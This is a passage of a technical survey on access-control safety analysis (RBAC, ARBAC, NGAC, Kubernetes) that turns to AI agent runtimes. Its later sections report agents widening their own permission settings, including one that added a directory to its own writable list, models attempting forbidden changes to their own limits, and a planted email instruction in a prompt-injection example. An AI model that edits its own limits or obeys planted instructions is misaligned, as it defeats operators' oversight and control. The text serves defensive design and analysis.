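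The analyst specifies which roles can gain statements and which can lose them, and assumes that other parties may make any change this allows. Every statement can only add members to a role. The policy therefore has a largest version, in which others have added everything they can, and a smallest version, in which they have removed everything they can. A program can work out the members in either version in polynomial time, which answers most of the questions an operator would ask:

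- Can a certain agent ever become a deployer? (Check the largest version.)
- Can anyone outside a fixed list ever become a deployer? (Check the largest version.)
- Will a certain agent always remain a deployer? (Check the smallest version.)
- Can the role of deployer ever become empty? (Check the smallest version.)

A containment question asks whether one role always includes another, for instance whether every deployer will always be a reviewer. Neither extreme version settles this, because both roles can change and the only counterexample may lie somewhere in between. Li and colleagues found that the difficulty depends on which kinds of statement the language allows:

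| Language | Containment questions |
|---|---|
| Neither intersections nor linked roles | polynomial time |
| Intersections | coNP-complete |
| Linked roles | PSPACE-complete |
| Both | decidable, in coNEXP (the counterpart of coNP for exponential time) |

Without intersections or linked roles, each membership follows from a single other membership, so the analyst can trace it back along one path. With intersections, a membership can depend on several others at once. If outsiders control 30 roles, they can put an agent into any of about a billion combinations of them, and only one of those combinations may be a counterexample.

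A fast way to check these combinations would also solve 3-SAT quickly, and nobody knows how to do that. A 3-SAT formula can be encoded with two roles for each variable, one for "true" and one for "false". The role Left contains the agents that have at least one of the two roles for every variable and, for every clause, at least one role that makes it true. The role Right contains the agents that have both roles for some variable. An agent in Left but not in Right has exactly one value for each variable, and those values satisfy the formula. So Right always includes Left exactly when the formula has no solution.

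Linked roles are hard to analyze because they allow chains of any length. For example, the statement Company.helper ← Company.helper.subagent adds the subagents of helpers to the helper role, then their subagents, and so on. Comparing two such roles requires comparing every sequence of role names through which someone could enter them. This is like checking whether one finite automaton (a simple machine that reads text one symbol at a time) accepts every text that another accepts, which is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

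An operator can often avoid a containment question by asking about a fixed list of agents instead. The operator can also write the policy so that the answer is obvious. For example, if the intersection in the first table is the only statement that defines Company.deployer, and nobody else can add another, then every deployer is a reviewer whatever the other parties do.

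## Roles and attributes that administrators can reassign

Trust management suits organisations that write separate policies. Within one organisation, operators more often use role-based access control (RBAC), in which users get permissions only through roles, such as author or reviewer. Administrators can assign and revoke roles under rules that the operator sets, called administrative RBAC (ARBAC). A rule can require that the recipient does not have a certain role. Such conditions make escalations harder to rule out, and commands in the 1976 access matrix model cannot include them.

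### An escalation in three steps

An ARBAC assignment rule has three parts: the role an administrator needs to use it, a condition on the recipient's current roles, and the role the recipient gets. A revocation rule specifies only who may remove which role, with no condition on the recipient's current roles.

Suppose the two-agent company switches to roles. The role `author` carries write access to the repository, and `releaser` carries read access to the deploy key. An agent with both could run its own code on the production server, so the operator declares the pair a dangerous capability. The lead agent administers the roles under three rules:

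| Rule | Who may use it | Condition on the recipient | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lead | has `reviewer`, lacks `author` | assigns `releaser` |
| 2 | lead | none | assigns `author` |
| 3 | lead | none | revokes `author` |

A worker starts as an author and reviewer. The lead agent can give it the forbidden pair in three steps:

| Step | Rule | Worker's roles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | reviewer |
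| 2 | 1 | reviewer, releaser |
| 3 | 2 | author, reviewer, releaser |

Rule 1 checks for authorship only when the worker becomes a releaser, and rule 2 checks nothing. Ferrara, Madhusudan and Parlato describe a similar loophole in *Security Analysis of Role-based Access Control through Program Verification*. A company lets people become recruiters only if they are not on the grievance committee. It also puts directors on the committee to let them read its minutes, so a director who is already a recruiter ends up with both roles.

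The standard question about such policies, called the role-reachability problem, is whether any sequence of assignments and revocations allowed by the rules can give a certain user a certain role, given the starting roles. This also covers sets of roles, because the analyst can add a new role whose only assignment rule requires the whole set, as Jha, Li and colleagues point out in *Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies*. In the example, a role `alarm` would require both `author` and `releaser`, and the worker could reach it in a fourth step.

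The operator can repair the policy by adding "lacks `releaser`" to rule 2. An agent that holds one role then cannot gain the other. But the worker could still write malicious code as an author, lose that role, become a releaser and deploy the code. To prevent this, the policy has to keep a record of who has ever been an author. The operator could add a role `has-written` that nobody can revoke, require it in rule 2 and forbid it in rule 1.

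### Why negative conditions make the analysis hard

An analyst can check a monotone system with a fixed set of agents by applying every rule until nothing changes. That method gives the wrong answer here because it ignores revocations. The worker remains an author, so rule 1 never applies and the policy looks safe. Ignoring deletions was harmless in the earlier models only because no command could require a right to be absent.

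The analyst could instead ignore the negative conditions, which would make the system monotone again. This never hides an escalation, but it causes false alarms. For example, the repaired policy would count as unsafe because the repair is a negative condition.

An exact analysis must therefore determine which combinations of roles the worker can hold at once. With n roles there are 2^n combinations, and the shortest escalation may pass through exponentially many of them. Jha and colleagues prove that role reachability is PSPACE-complete. It is in PSPACE because a search that guesses each next step needs to remember only the worker's current roles, which takes one bit per role. Savitch's theorem turns any such guessing procedure into an ordinary algorithm that uses at most about the square of the memory. To show that the problem is as hard as any in PSPACE, they encode a Turing machine with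 a limited tape, in much the same way as the proof for access matrices without creation.

Sasturkar, Yang and colleagues also prove in *Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control* (2011) that the problem is PSPACE-complete. They connect it to planning in artificial intelligence, where a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal.

### Restrictions that make it easier

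Jha and colleagues worked out how the difficulty changes when a policy does without certain features. One of these is a mutual exclusion constraint, which directly forbids anyone from holding too many roles from a given set:

| Conditions on assignment | Mutual exclusion | Revocation | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive and negative | no | yes | PSPACE-complete |
| positive only | yes | yes | PSPACE-complete |
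| positive and negative | no | no | NP-complete |
| positive only | yes | no | NP-complete |
| positive only | no | yes | linear time |
| none | yes | yes | polynomial time |

Banning negative conditions doesn't help if the policy still has mutual exclusion, because each can replace the other. For example, an operator can make two roles exclusive by allowing each to be assigned only when the other is absent.

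Without revocation, a user can gain each role only once, so an escalation has at most as many steps as there are roles. This puts the problem in NP, but choosing which roles to take can still be hard. An encoding of a 3-SAT formula represents each variable as a role that the worker can get only while it lacks a role called `start`. The variable is true if the worker has its role and false otherwise. Once the worker takes `start`, these values can't change. Each clause also has a role, which requires `start`, the previous clause's role and at least one of the clause's three terms to be true. The worker can get the last clause's role exactly when the formula has a solution.

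If all conditions are positive and no roles are mutually exclusive, the analyst can again ignore revocation and treat each assignment rule as an implication, such as "reviewer and on-call implies releaser". If assignments have no conditions, the analyst can first revoke as many of the user's roles as the rules permit, then check whether any rule assigns the target role without breaking a mutual exclusion constraint. Jha and colleagues note that the Oracle database belongs to this last class.

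An operator who needs negative conditions can limit the number of mixed roles, meaning roles that some rules require and others forbid. If there are none, the user should collect every role that some rule requires and drop or avoid every role that some rule forbids. These aims never conflict, so a simple greedy algorithm finds the answer. With a mixed role, the user may need to hold it at one step and not at another, as with `author` in the example, which rule 1 forbids and the `alarm` rule requires.

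*MOHAWK* (Jayaraman, Tripunitara and colleagues, 2013) reports a proof by Stoller and colleagues that the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of mixed roles. The running time may grow exponentially with that number but only polynomially with the rest of the policy. A policy with 200 roles, five of them mixed, has only 32 combinations of mixed roles. If every rule requires at most one role to be present, the exponential growth instead depends only on the number of roles that nobody can revoke.

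### Administrators who appoint administrators

These results assume separate administration, meaning that no rule assigns or revokes an administrative role. The set of available rules then never changes, and the analyst needs to track only the roles of the user in question. An agent system breaks this assumption if the lead agent can promote a worker to lead. The problem remains PSPACE-complete, but a direct search must track every agent's roles. With 40 agents and 12 roles, there are 2^480 possible role assignments.

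Ferrara, Madhusudan and Parlato, in *Policy Analysis for Self-administrated Role-Based Access Control*, prove that tracking k + 1 users is enough, where k is the number of administrative roles. They start with any escalation and simplify it:

1. Call a user essential if, at some step, that user is the only holder of the administrative role that the step requires.
2. Leave out all role changes for users who are not essential, except for the one who reaches the target role. Every remaining step still has an administrator to carry it out.
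3. For each essential user, leave out all role changes after the last step at which the user is essential.
4. An essential user now keeps that administrative role until the end, so nobody else can later be its only holder. Each essential user therefore accounts for a different administrative role, and there are at most k of them.

With two administrative roles, the analyst can examine three agents at a time while the others keep their starting roles. Three agents and 12 roles give 2^36 possible role assignments, or about 69 billion. The three-agent limit doesn't depend on how many agents the system has, so it also covers agents that don't exist yet. If new agents start without roles, adding k + 1 of them to the analysis is enough for a system with k administrative roles, however many agents it eventually starts.

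*Automated Symbolic Analysis of ARBAC-Policies* (Armando and Ranise, 2010) had already presented a method that works for any finite number of users and roles, even if the analyst doesn't know the number. The method allows only a restricted form of negative condition.

Ferrara and colleagues also note that if administrators are computer programs, they may help a user escalate without conspiring, because the user may be exploiting them. Similarly, an AI agent that follows a planted instruction need not be conspiring with the attacker who planted it.

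### Searching policies with thousands of roles

Mohawk, a tool that Jayaraman and colleagues built, starts with a small version of the policy that contains the target role and the administrative roles. It passes this version to a model checker, a program that searches a system's possible states. If the model checker finds no escalation, Mohawk adds the roles mentioned in the conditions for the target role and checks again, then adds the roles mentioned in the conditions for those, and so on. Every escalation it finds is real, because the smaller policy contains only rules from the full one. Mohawk can conclude that the policy is safe only when it has no more roles to add and the model checker still finds no escalation.

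Mohawk also calculates how many steps the model checker needs to search. With n roles, the shortest escalation has at most 2^(n−1) + 1 steps, because it never needs to repeat a combination of the roles other than the target. Many roles need to change only once, for example because no rule forbids them. Jayaraman and colleagues take these roles out of the exponent and add one step for each.

The resulting limit can be too low. Suppose an agent starts with no roles, can gain and lose `author` at any time, and has to pass three checks to become a releaser:

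- `check-1` requires `author`.
- `check-2` requires `check-1` and forbids `author`.
- `check-3` requires `check-2` and `author`.
- `releaser` requires `check-3`.

The formula gives 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 steps, but the shortest escalation takes seven because the agent has to become an author, stop being one and become one again. A search that stopped at six would wrongly find the policy safe. If k roles change at most once and m others may change repeatedly, the shortest escalation has at most (k + 1)·2^m steps, which is eight here, because it never repeats a combination of the m roles between two of the one-time changes.

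VAC, which Ferrara, Madhusudan and colleagues, in *Vac*, describe, first prunes the policy. Three of its pruning rules show the idea:

- If two rules assign the same role and have the same administrator, and the conditions of one include all those of the other, the stricter rule is redundant.
- If two rules differ only in that one requires a certain role and the other forbids it, VAC merges them and drops that condition.
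- If no rule requires a role and an administrator is always available to revoke it, VAC can ignore the role.

VAC then translates the pruned policy into a program that counts the users in certain combinations of roles. This program allows everything the policy allows, and possibly more, so if it never reaches the target role, the policy is safe. If it does reach the role, the policy may still be safe, so VAC checks the result with an exact translation that tracks k + 1 users.

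Both teams tested their tools on a model of a bank and on large generated policies:

| Policy | Roles | Rules | Mohawk | VAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank with 10 branches | 343 | about 2,200 | 48 s | 0.1 s |
| Bank with 40 branches | 1,363 | about 8,900 | out of memory | 0.2 to 0.7 s |
| Generated, polynomial class | 40,000 | 200,000 | 2 min 35 s | 1.6 s |
| Generated, NP-complete class | 40,000 | 200,000 | 2 min 9 s | 1.1 s |
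| Generated, PSPACE-complete class | 40,000 | 200,000 | 2 min 45 s | 1.6 s |

VAC ran on a newer computer with four times the memory, which explains only part of the difference. All the policies in the table contain an escalation, so the times measure how quickly the tools find one, not how quickly they prove safety. VAC proved that two other versions of the bank, each with 531 roles and 2,000 users, are safe in about a quarter of a second.

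The results are weaker evidence about hard policies. VAC's pruning left at most four roles in any generated policy, so almost nothing remained to search. The bank's errors were also easy to find. The bank lets each employee hold at most three of the five roles in a division and enforces this with six conditional rules for each role. To create an error, Jayaraman and colleagues added rules that assign four of the roles unconditionally. Each new rule makes the six older rules for the same role redundant, and pruning removes them at once.

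Pruning is sometimes much less effective. When Ferrara and colleagues asked whether managers could also collect four of those roles, their pruning kept 468 of the bank's 612 roles. In older experiments by Jha and colleagues, a model checker took 73 seconds to analyze a random policy with only 25 roles and 79 rules, and another program ran out of memory on it. An operator therefore can't tell from a policy's size how hard it will be to analyze, and should run the tool on the policy itself.

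### Attributes and groups

Attribute-based access control generalises roles by making a user's permissions depend on attributes, such as department, clearance or project. Users can also inherit attributes from groups. *Reachability Analysis for Attributes in ABAC with Group Hierarchy* (Gupta and Sandhu, 2021) proves that deciding which attributes a user can obtain in such a system is PSPACE-complete in general, and gives polynomial-time algorithms for restricted cases.

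Groups provide another way around negative conditions. In one of their examples, an administrator may give a graduate student access to room 1.02 only if the student lacks access to room 2.01. But the administrators can give the student access to room 1.02 first, and then give access to room 2.01 to a group from which the student's group inherits. The student then has access to both rooms, though nobody assigned access to room 2.01 to the student directly.

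Next Generation Access Control (NGAC), an American national standard, represents attributes as a graph. Links lead from users to their attributes and on to broader attributes. Other links connect user attributes to resource attributes, and each carries a right such as `read`. A user has a right to a resource if a path from the user to the resource includes a link carrying that right. Commands can add or remove parts of the graph, and any new access counts as an escalation.

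Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model*, prove that deciding safety is coNP-complete if the set of possible users, attributes and resources is finite and every command performs one operation. They use the sequence of commands as evidence of an escalation but set no limit on its length. The assumptions they later add for their algorithm do limit it, because they let anyone delete any link at any time and allow conditions to require only that other links are absent. The agents can therefore clear the graph and then add the links of the forbidden path one by one, so the shortest escalation needs at most one command for each link in the original graph and one for each link in the path.

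The proof that the problem is hard uses 3-colouring, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether each point in a network can be given one of three colours so that no two neighbours match. In the proof's graph, every path from the user to the resource passes through the points in turn and takes a red, green or blue link at each. Links that would give neighbours the same colour cannot exist together, so the user can reach the resource exactly when the network has a valid colouring.

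Their algorithm lists every possible link and records which pairs conflict. A set of links without conflicts is called independent, and it is maximal if adding any other link would cause a conflict. The algorithm searches each maximal independent set for a forbidden path. Smaller sets need no separate check, because adding links never destroys a path.

This method assumes that when two links conflict, each requires the absence of the other. Suppose an agent may join a group only while the group has no access to the deploy key, but an administrator may give the group access at any time. The agent can join first and get the key afterwards. The algorithm would treat the two links as incompatible and wrongly report that the system is safe. An operator should make sure the assumption holds before using the method.

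The running time depends mainly on the number of maximal independent sets. With n possible links there can be up to 3^(n/3) of these sets, which happens when the links form separate groups of three and each link excludes the other two in its group. Real policies often have this structure. For example, if each of 40 agents can be an author, a reviewer or a releaser, but only one at a time, there are 3^40 maximal sets, or about 12 billion billion.

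Most of those sets differ only in the roles of irrelevant agents. A path from one agent never passes through another, so the analyst can examine one agent at a time and leave out the other agents' links. The remaining difficulty comes from conflicts between links that all the agents share. Tan and colleagues have not yet tested their algorithm on real or artificial policies.

### Kubernetes and agents that administer roles

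In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on clusters of machines, roles only add permissions, and there are no negative conditions. A record called a role binding gives a role to a user, a group or a program. By default, a user can create or change a role, or create a binding for it, only if that user already holds every permission in the role over the same part of the cluster. The exceptions are the `escalate` permission, which lets its holder put permissions into a role without having them, and the `bind` permission, which lets its holder give out a role without having its permissions.

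For agents without either exception, this is attenuation applied to roles, and it has the same gap. A worker can still collect both permissions, as in the original escalation, if the lead and operations agents may both create bindings. If only the lead agent may create them, it can't pass on the key because it doesn't have that permission.

The test covers only changes to roles and bindings. An agent allowed to start programs in one part of the cluster can run them under any service account there and use that account's permissions. An agent allowed to impersonate another user can act with that user's permissions. The analyst has to include both actions as commands.

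The default rule also makes it hard to put an agent in charge of other agents' roles. Under the company's ARBAC policy, the lead agent could assign `author` and `releaser` without having either role. In Kubernetes, it would need the permissions of both, so it would hold the dangerous capability from the start. The operator could give it `bind` for the two roles instead, but a binding can name any recipient, so the lead agent could assign both roles to itself in two steps.

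## Permission to change the rules

Classical analysis fixes the commands in advance and lets only the matrix change. But agent runtimes usually keep their permission rules in settings files, which an agent, a plugin or an approval service may be able to edit. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) describes an agent that received a request for a new file. Its settings did not allow it to save anything in its user's home directory. The agent therefore put the directory on its own list of writable locations and then saved the file. An analysis of the original rules would have missed this, because the rule that allowed the write did not exist yet.

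### Policy edits as commands

The analysis works again if the policy becomes an object in the matrix and each kind of edit becomes a command. Suppose the two-agent company keeps PASS_KEY but writes a deny rule that blocks it. A command cannot test whether a deny rule is absent, so the matrix records the opposite fact. When someone deletes the rule, the right `lifted` appears in the policy's own cell:

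```
command LIFT(editor)
  if   edit in (editor, Policy)
  then enter lifted into (Policy, Policy)

command PASS_KEY(giver, receiver)
  if   delegate in (giver, giver)
  and  read in (giver, Key)
  and  worker in (receiver, receiver)
  and  lifted in (Policy, Policy)
  then enter read into (receiver, Key)
```

If nobody holds `edit` to Policy, PASS_KEY never applies and the company is safe. If the lead agent holds it, the shortest escalation takes five steps, LIFT followed by the original four. Deleting a deny rule has the same form as granting a right, so the system stays monotone. An analyst can ignore the possibility that someone restores the rule later, as with other reversible deletions. A policy with several deny rules needs a separate `lifted` right for each, and the command for a call must test the `lifted` rights for all the deny rules that match the call.

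An agent might also write a rule that nobody anticipated, but a rule can only allow or refuse calls the runtime can already carry out. The analyst can therefore make the list of commands fixed again by including all of those calls, even the ones the current policy forbids, and making each depend on the policy.

An agent that may make any edit to the policy effectively holds every right the policy controls, because it can change the policy to allow a call and then make the call. An analyst can therefore model it as having those rights from the start. If the policy also governs other agents, the agent can give them the same rights. The only limits that still apply are those that something else enforces, such as the operating system's file permissions. An operator who lets others edit the policy therefore needs to know which edits are harmless.

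### Edits that never shrink the denied set

*When Answering Is Administering* found that several widely used runtimes let whoever answers permission prompts loosen the operator's rules. Refusing every edit would fix this, but it would also disable "always allow" answers, which work by saving a new rule. The paper therefore asks which edits a runtime can safely accept, and sets the question up as follows:

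- A policy R is a finite collection of rules. Each rule allows, asks about or denies the calls that match its pattern.
- A reader is any check that consults the policy and refuses some actions. The permission check is one reader, and a sandbox that limits which files and hosts a running command can reach may contain others.
- The denied set M(R) contains every action that some reader refuses under R. Ask rules add nothing to it, because the party making the edits may also be the one answering the prompts.
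- A filter is the part of the runtime that accepts or refuses each edit.

Let R₀ be the operator's starting policy and M(R₀) the set of actions it denies. A filter is safe if no sequence of accepted edits permits an action in M(R₀). This definition counts every action that the operator denied at the start as a dangerous capability.

Suppose that the filter can read the current rules but has no record of who wrote them. The first theorem states that such a filter is safe if and only if every edit u that it accepts at a policy R satisfies

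M(u(R)) ⊇ M(R)

where u(R) is the policy after the edit. One half of the proof is an induction. If no accepted edit shrinks the denied set, then M(R₀) ⊆ M(R₁) ⊆ M(R₂) and so on, and everything denied at the start stays denied.

For the other half, suppose the filter accepts an edit at R that permits some action R denies. R may contain rules that a plugin added, but the operator could also have written exactly R as the starting policy. The filter is given the same rules in both cases, so it would accept the same edit in both. In the second case, the edit lifts a restriction that the operator wrote, so the filter is not safe.

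The drawback is that a plugin that blocks `git push` during a release cannot unblock it afterwards, because the operator might have written the rule. A filter that checks an edit without access to the current rules must refuse even more, because it can accept only edits that cannot shrink the denied set of any policy.

In Claude Code's permission check, a deny rule overrides any allow rule. An edit can add, replace or remove allow, ask or deny rules, which makes nine types of edit. Only removing deny rules or replacing the list of deny rules can shrink the set of calls that this check denies. Replacing the list drops every old rule that the new list leaves out, even though the edit may look like a new restriction. The researchers tried all nine types, and the results matched the theorem.

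Other programs that read the rules can reverse this pattern. A network sandbox may treat allow rules as its list of permitted hosts, so it refuses fewer hosts when an allow rule is added. A filter that protects only deny rules would miss this change.

An edit can also remove a prompt without changing any deny rule, for example by saving a more permissive mode for later sessions. To protect the operator's prompts too, the filter must rank outcomes from least to most strict (allow, prompt, deny) and reject any saved edit that makes the outcome of any call less strict.

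A safe filter lets the analyst leave edits out of the search. Calls denied at the start stay denied whatever edits the filter accepts, and the search can treat all other calls as available from the beginning.

### Why wildcards make deletions hard to check

Deleting a deny rule is harmless if the remaining deny rules cover everything it matched. How hard this is to check depends on which wildcards the patterns use. *When Answering Is Administering* considers three kinds: `?` matches one character other than a slash, `*` matches any text without a slash, and `**` matches any text.

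If all the patterns use the same kind, the check takes polynomial time. Suppose that `**` is the only wildcard, and someone wants to delete the rule `git push **` while the rules `git **` and `npm **` remain. The method has two steps:

1. Replace each wildcard in the deleted pattern with a character that no pattern uses, such as #. This gives the single string `git push #`.
2. Test whether any one of the remaining rules matches that string.

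Here `git **` matches `git push #`, so the deletion is harmless. The test is reliable because no rule contains the character #. A rule can match the string only if one of its wildcards matches the #, and that wildcard would also match any other text in the same place. If no remaining rule matched, `git push #` would be a command that only the deleted rule blocked.

The shortcut fails when patterns mix two kinds. Suppose that someone deletes `logs/**` and only `logs/*` remains. The string `logs/#` matches `logs/*`, but the deletion would expose files in subfolders, such as `logs/may/errors`. Several rules can also cover a deleted rule jointly when none of them covers it alone. Take the pattern `a**b**c` and three remaining rules:

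| Slash between a and b | Slash between b and c | Remaining rule that matches |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes or no | `a**/**b**c` |
| no | yes | `a*b**/**c` |
| no | no | `a**b*c` |

Together the three rules match everything that the deleted rule did. Without the third, the text `abc` would no longer be denied.

Each gap in the pattern acts as a yes-or-no variable whose value depends on whether the gap contains a slash. Each remaining rule covers the combinations of values that satisfy its conditions. The three rules in the table correspond to the formula "x₁, or (not x₁ and x₂), or not x₂", which is true for all values of x₁ and x₂. In general, the deletion is harmless exactly when the corresponding formula is true for every combination of values.

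Deciding whether a formula of this form is always true is coNP-complete, because it is always true exactly when its negation, a set of clauses as in 3-SAT, has no solution. Checking a deletion is therefore coNP-hard with these two kinds of wildcard, and the paper proves the same for any other two.

Command rules in Claude Code use one kind of wildcard, so an exact check takes little compute, but its path rules use all three kinds. A runtime can instead allow a deletion only if a single remaining rule covers the deleted rule. Comparing two rules this way takes time proportional to the product of their patterns' lengths. This check would reject the harmless deletion in the table, but it never accepts a dangerous one.

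The filter must also make the comparison separately for each set of settings files that a session might load, because a temporary rule that covers a deleted one may later disappear. In simulations, a filter that pooled all the files lost one of the operator's restrictions in 238 of 20,000 runs.

### Recording who wrote each rule

A runtime that labels each rule with its author can accept more edits. Write R_c for the rules that party c wrote. When party e proposes an edit u, the filter accepts it if

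M(u(R)_c) ⊇ M(R_c) for every party c other than e.

The second theorem in *When Answering Is Administering* states that this filter protects every party's restrictions while letting each party lift any restriction that nobody else imposed. The plugin that blocked `git push` can now unblock it, unless the operator or another plugin has blocked it too.

The labels must distinguish every party that needs protection from another party. If they separate only the operator from everyone else, the operator's rules are secure, but one plugin can delete another's rules, a security plugin's rules, for example. A runtime can provide this coarser protection just by keeping a copy of what the operator's rules denied at the start.

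It might seem enough to check each edit for the actions that it newly permits, and to accept the edit if only the editor's own rules denied those actions. The theorem includes a counterexample, in which a plugin edits a policy where the operator has denied `git push`:

| Edit by the plugin | Rules that deny `git push` afterwards | Why the check accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| adds its own copy of the rule | operator's and plugin's | it permits nothing new |
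| deletes the operator's rule | plugin's | the copy still denies the call |
| deletes its own copy | none | only the plugin's rule denied the call |

Each edit passes, but together they lift the operator's restriction. The filter in the theorem refuses the second edit because it checks the operator's rules separately, and after that edit they would no longer deny the call. Analysts can't assume that adding a restriction never helps an escalation. It usually can't, but it does here because the check on the next edit takes the copy into account.

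Labels also let a runtime avoid the wildcard problem by accepting an edit only if every rule it deletes or replaces carries the editor's own label. This check never compares patterns, but it protects everyone as well as the filters that do, and it was about a hundred times faster in the paper's tests. But it refuses some harmless edits to other people's rules, such as deleting a duplicate.

Labels also make plugins easier to uninstall. Gemini CLI tags each rule an extension adds with the extension's name, and removes exactly those rules when the extension stops. A runtime without labels cannot distinguish a plugin's rule from an identical one the operator wrote, so clean-up may delete the wrong one. Choi and colleagues found that delegation needs similar records, because the current permissions alone do not determine what a revocation should remove.

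Labels on rules do not help when the program enforcing them permits everything on its allow list and nothing else. If one author adds a host to a sandbox's network allow list, commands can reach that host even if another author wanted it blocked. The runtime has to refuse such additions or read the list from a place that other parties cannot edit.

### Saved "always allow" answers

When somebody answers a prompt with "always allow", the runtime writes a new rule, which is often broader than the command they approved. For example, if a person approves `git tag`, the runtime may save an allow rule for every git command. Whether the new rule overrides an existing deny rule on `git push` depends on how the runtime resolves conflicts between rules.

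The third theorem gives each rule a rank. The highest-ranked rules that match a call decide the outcome, and deny wins a tie. Saving answers is then safe for every set of operator deny rules if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- No saved rule ever ranks above any of the operator's deny rules.
- Each saved rule covers only the exact call that the prompt asked about.

Under the first condition, a saved rule cannot override a deny rule. Under the second, a saved rule applies only to the call in the prompt, and the runtime does not prompt for calls that the policy denies, so the saved rule has no denial to override. If both conditions fail, the saved rule also covers a call that was not in the prompt, and it outranks some deny rule. If an operator had denied that call with the lower-ranked rule, the saved rule would override the denial.

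If deny always overrides allow, the first condition holds however wide the saved rule is. If the last matching rule wins, saved answers come after the operator's rules, so the runtime may save only the exact call. The researchers simulated 5,000 runs for each way of combining rules and counted those that lost a restriction:

| How the runtime settles conflicts | Saves all commands with the same first word | Saves only the exact call | Saves the wide rule at a low rank |
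|---|---|---|---|
| Deny overrides allow | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Last match wins | 2,567 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest priority wins | 2,591 | 0 | 0 |

An exhaustive check of a small model with three calls and three ranks also showed that restrictions were lost in 8,946 of its 12,096 combinations. These were exactly the combinations that are unsafe under the theorem.

The theorem covers only the permission check. A runtime may also use a saved allow rule to decide how tightly to confine a command. In that case, even a rule for the exact call can weaken the sandbox.

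### Predictions for existing runtimes

According to the theorems, the safety of a design depends only on what other parties may change, how each reader combines matching rules, and whether the runtime records authors. *When Answering Is Administering* used these three facts to predict the outcome for thirteen permission designs in ten agent systems, and all the predictions were correct. Five of the designs kept the operator's restrictions and seven did not. In the remaining design, OpenAI's Codex, the permission check kept them but the sandbox did not.

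The evidence is stronger for some designs than for others. For five designs in four systems (Codex, Gemini CLI, opencode and Goose), the researchers wrote down the prediction and the criterion for success before the first run. In Gemini CLI, they predicted that a saved answer would override the operator's deny rules only below a certain priority, and in runs at eight priorities, the behavior changed exactly there. For four of the other designs, the researchers only compared the prediction with the source code or the policy model, which is a weaker test because both the prediction and the check came from reading the design. They also chose designs in which another party can change the rules, so seven failures out of thirteen says little about agent runtimes in general.

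The proposed repair is a single filter at the step where the runtime applies and saves every edit. The researchers compared seven filters in a simulation of 20,000 random runs, in which three parties made edits and could work together against the operator. The four filters that satisfy the theorems lost none of the operator's restrictions. A filter that protected only deny rules lost a sandbox restriction in more than a third of the runs. The simulation used a model of the settings, but the researchers also built the repair into copies of Claude Code. The operator's rules held there on every route they tested.

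The repair should break very little. Of 2,227 plugins the researchers fetched from a marketplace, 253 have a component that can answer prompts, but only two send policy updates. Both would keep working because their updates change only the current session's directories and mode, which the repair still allows. Banning outside parties from answering prompts would be far more disruptive.

### Automatic narrowing and approved widening

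Some runtimes change the policy deliberately during a task. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system in which a language model writes a policy for each task and revises it as the agent learns more. Suppose that a user asks an agent to do whatever a certain email from Alice says:

1. The first policy only allows the agent to search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack. The model proposes to allow reading email and posting to Slack, which widens the policy and so needs approval.
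3. The agent learns the user's Slack name. The model proposes to limit posts to that name, and the change takes effect automatically because it only narrows the policy.
4. One of the messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if it fools the model into proposing to allow this, the change needs approval.

Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula about values such as numbers and text can be true. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the solver checks whether A(P′) ⊆ A(P) for the proposed policy P′. If so, Progent applies the update automatically. Otherwise the update needs approval, even if it removes ten permissions and adds only one. The set of allowed calls can therefore only shrink between approvals. This check is a filter of the kind in the first theorem, since it uses the current rules but not information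 about who wrote them, so no safe filter with the same information could apply more updates automatically.

Progent's rules can contain regular expressions, which can express all three kinds of wildcard, so the comparison is also hard in the worst case. If the solver runs out of time, the runtime should treat the update as a widening.

In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks with planted instructions, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. But this test automatically approved every update that widened the policy, so the result reflects the model's skill at writing policies more than the guarantee. When a person reviewed the first policy and every widening, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates widened the policy, so reviewing them takes little effort. A careless approver can still undo the protection, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. Zhou and Zhang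 likewise list the authority to update the policy among the things such checks depend on.

For escalation analysis, each approval is a command that can widen the policy. The operator can either include all possible approvals from the start, which may cause many false alarms, or repeat the analysis after each approval.

Progent also supports a fixed policy that takes precedence over the changing one. Any call that the fixed policy explicitly forbids stays forbidden, whatever the model proposes or the user approves. The paper also states that the combined policy allows nothing outside the fixed one. This is wrong for calls that the fixed policy does not mention, because the paper's own algorithm leaves those to the changing policy. An operator who relies on the fixed policy should therefore explicitly forbid every dangerous call in it.

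A ceiling on all permissions avoids this gap. Zhang and Zhang propose a fixed limit on the effects an agent can have, and let its active permissions grow or shrink within that limit. The operator then needs to check only whether the ceiling includes the dangerous capability. In Agent libOS, Zhang makes human approval an additional condition for an action, so approval cannot replace a missing capability token. Restoring an agent from a saved checkpoint could also act as a policy edit, since the checkpoint may contain rights the operator has since revoked. The runtime therefore restores only the rights that the agent's current permissions still allow.

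### Settings that no agent can write

The simplest approach is to stop agents from changing the settings that limit them. Hossain and Mahmud divide an agent's settings into three groups. The first determines what the agent may do, such as which tools are on. The second determines where it may act and who may reach it. The third controls enforcement, including the list of forbidden commands. Their runtime lets an agent change only the first group. A check in the configuration tool blocks changes to six protected settings in the other two.

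They compared this check with instructions in the agent's prompt. Some requests named the setting to change, and others only described a goal, such as making the agent reachable from a laptop on the same wifi. The table shows how often one recent model, GPT-5.6 Luna, managed to save a forbidden change:

| Protection | Request describes a goal | Request names the setting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
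| Prompt that names the forbidden settings | 10 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Prompt that describes the forbidden effects | 0 of 36 | 19 of 36 |
| Check in the configuration tool | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Each prompt worked only against requests phrased in the same terms. Across this model and a smaller one, with two versions of the tool's descriptions, the models attempted 65 of 167 possible changes, and the check let none through. That result follows from the code, but the attempts show that models try to widen their own limits during ordinary work.

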